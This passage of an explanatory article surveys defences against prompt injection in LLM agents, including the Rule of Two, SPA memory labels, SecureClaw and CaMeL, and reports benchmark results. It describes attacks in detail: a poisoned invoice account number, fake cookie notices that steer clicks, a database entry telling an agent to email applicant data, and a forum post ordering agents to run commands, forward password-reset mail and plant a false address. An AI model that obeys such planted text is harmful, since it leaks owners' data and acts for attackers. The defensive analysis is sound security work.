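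An email assistant normally has all three properties. Meta suggests removing A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, removing B by running the assistant in a test environment without real data, or restricting C so that the assistant writes only to trusted recipients or after the owner has checked the draft. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

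The rule is easy to remember and check, but it is coarse. An agent with A and C but no private data could still pass a hostile post on to other agents on a forum like Moltbook, even if it seems harmless to its owner. Persistent memory causes a bigger problem because the rule applies to a single session. An agent might read the forum in one session, then start another with access to mail but not the forum. If it saved something from a hostile post to MEMORY.md, the second session also has untrusted input, so an owner following the rule has to count such notes under A.

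### Keeping the separation in memory

Girrens and Wang built SPA for this case. In their example, an agent reads an emailed invoice on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. A criminal has put their own account number on the invoice. Even if Monday's email is hidden from Tuesday's planner, the planner could correctly decide to pay the invoice and still use the criminal's account.

SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its labels, and a short description that the planner wrote before it ran the job. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description, such as "payment details from Acme's invoice", and writes a plan that retrieves the stored value. The labels come back with the value. The software checks the whole plan before running any of it, and rejects the plan if payments require trusted input.

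It would also reject an honest invoice, since that comes from outside too. This explains SPA's results on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4 nano:

| SPA set-up | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, single requests | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and labels, single requests | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan, several requests with memory | 62.5% | 0.3% |
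| Fixed plan and labels, several requests with memory | 35.3% | 0.2% |

For single requests, labels stopped the last four of 949 attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. AgentDojo may understate the benefit of labels, because most of its attacks try to add actions, which the fixed plan already prevents. The benchmark contains few attacks like the false account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it barely tests delayed attacks through memory. Here too, the drop in completed tasks is more certain than the security benefit.

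Hiding stored values from the planner only slightly reduced how often the agent retrieved earlier results. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without labels and 89.9% with them.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name that keeps secrets out of the agent's memory. When a tool returns sensitive data, a gateway stores it outside the model's reach and gives the model a reference number with a short summary. The agent can save the number and use it in later requests, but only a separate program, the executor, can exchange it for the data. The executor also handles every outgoing action, and carries it out only if it exactly matches a request approved under the rules. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor blocks the action.

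Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. They report that attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on the plain agent and 0.6% of the time on SecureClaw. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. In a separate test, secrets leaked through shared memory in 51.6% of cases on the plain agent and in none on SecureClaw.

SecureClaw lets its model read the summaries and plan around them, which keeps the agent more useful but weakens the guarantee. Rules rather than a model produce the summaries, which can include up to 512 characters from each text field. That is enough for a false statement or an instruction, which the model could save and act on later. The executor would then block forbidden actions, but it can't determine whether a permitted action is what the owner wanted.

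### Where these designs struggle

A fixed plan works badly when the agent has to look at a page to know what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to prepare for whatever might appear, such as a login page, a cookie banner or a browser that was already open. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of alternatives that never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents.

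That is better than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen, but preparing alternatives doesn't help if the page contains the instructions the agent must follow, as when an agent joins Moltbook or installs a program. The planner can't know what to put in the plan without reading those instructions, and reading them removes the protection.

An attacker can also use false information to misdirect an agent without changing its plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Because the agent's plan included a step to deal with cookie notices, it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, makes such deception harder, but the team developed attacks aimed at both checks.

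Labels can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to also email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the entry as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. The researchers' fix passes outside data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't see. With this fix, none of the attacks in their benchmark worked on any of the five models. OpenClaw creates a similar problem when it loads MEMORY.md into the system prompt.

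Somebody also has to write the rules for which tools may receive which data. A company can pay an engineer to do this, but the owner of a home assistant would have to do it for every service they connect. Rules that are too strict block normal work, and the owner may respond by approving everything, while loose rules let the criminal's account number through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommends agents built for narrower jobs. That still seems right for an agent with access to a mailbox and a command line.

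### A worked design for a forum-reading agent

Suppose an agent checks a public forum every 30 minutes for news about a program its owner uses. It sends the owner a digest and keeps notes. It also has access to the owner's email and a command line, which it needs for other jobs.

In a fake bug report, an attacker tells AI agents to run a repair command, send recent password-reset emails to a support address, and remember that address as the official one. The attacker also falsely claims that the program's latest version destroys data, and tells everyone to return to an older version that has a known security hole.

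| Protection so far | Run the command | Send out the emails | Plant the address | Mislead the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Filter | If the post gets through | If the post gets through | If the post gets through | Possible |
| Separate reader | If the planner sees the summary | If the planner sees the summary | Possible | Possible |
| Fixed plan | No | No | Possible | Possible |
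| Labels and rules | No | No | Only as an untrusted note | Possible |

Without protection, the heartbeat loads the post into the main session, where the same model reads it and chooses the next action. If the model obeys, it can carry out all three orders within seconds. The planted address remains after the moderators delete the post.

A filter may catch the post at first, but the attacker can reword it as a routine maintenance notice and try again half an hour later, or test it on a copy of the filter beforehand. The false claim about the new version contains no instruction, so a filter for injected instructions isn't designed to catch it.

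Next, the owner gives the forum to a reader without tools, which returns a topic and a short summary for each post. The reader can't run the command, but its summary might repeat the instruction to run it. The heartbeat must therefore run in its own session, and the software must deliver the digest without adding it to the main conversation. Otherwise the planner will read the attacker's text the next time the owner asks a question.

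The owner then fixes the plan: fetch new posts, have the reader summarise them, save the relevant summaries, and send the digest to the owner. Because this job is the same every time, the owner needs to check the plan only once, and the usual drawback of planning in advance almost disappears. The plan has no step that opens the mailbox or the command line, and the post can't add one. However, its summary can still be saved with the false support address in it.

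A week later, the owner has a problem with the program and asks the agent to write to support. Without labels, the agent might retrieve the planted address and email private details to the attacker. With SPA's method, the retrieved address is labeled as untrusted text from the forum. Recipients must come from the owner or the address book, so the software blocks the email and prompts the owner, showing where the address came from. Under a similar rule, notes from the forum can't determine a command.

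The whole arrangement can be checked against the Rule of Two. The forum job reads untrusted text, but it has no private data and can write only to the owner. The email job needs its own restrictions because strangers can write to the mailbox too. The command line should be available only in a session that loads neither forum notes nor mail. A sandbox and a credential broker limit the damage if the software that enforces these restrictions has a flaw.

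The agent can no longer reply to a post, try out a tip or follow a promising link unless the owner writes a new plan and new rules for each of these actions.

The remaining risk is that the owner believes a false claim in a post. The reader summarises the post accurately, the plan runs as written, and the digest tells the owner that the latest version destroys data. The owner, who trusts the agent, installs the older version by hand, and no rule applies because the agent didn't install it. The digest could name the author of each post and include a link to the program's official release notes, which the owner would still have to open.
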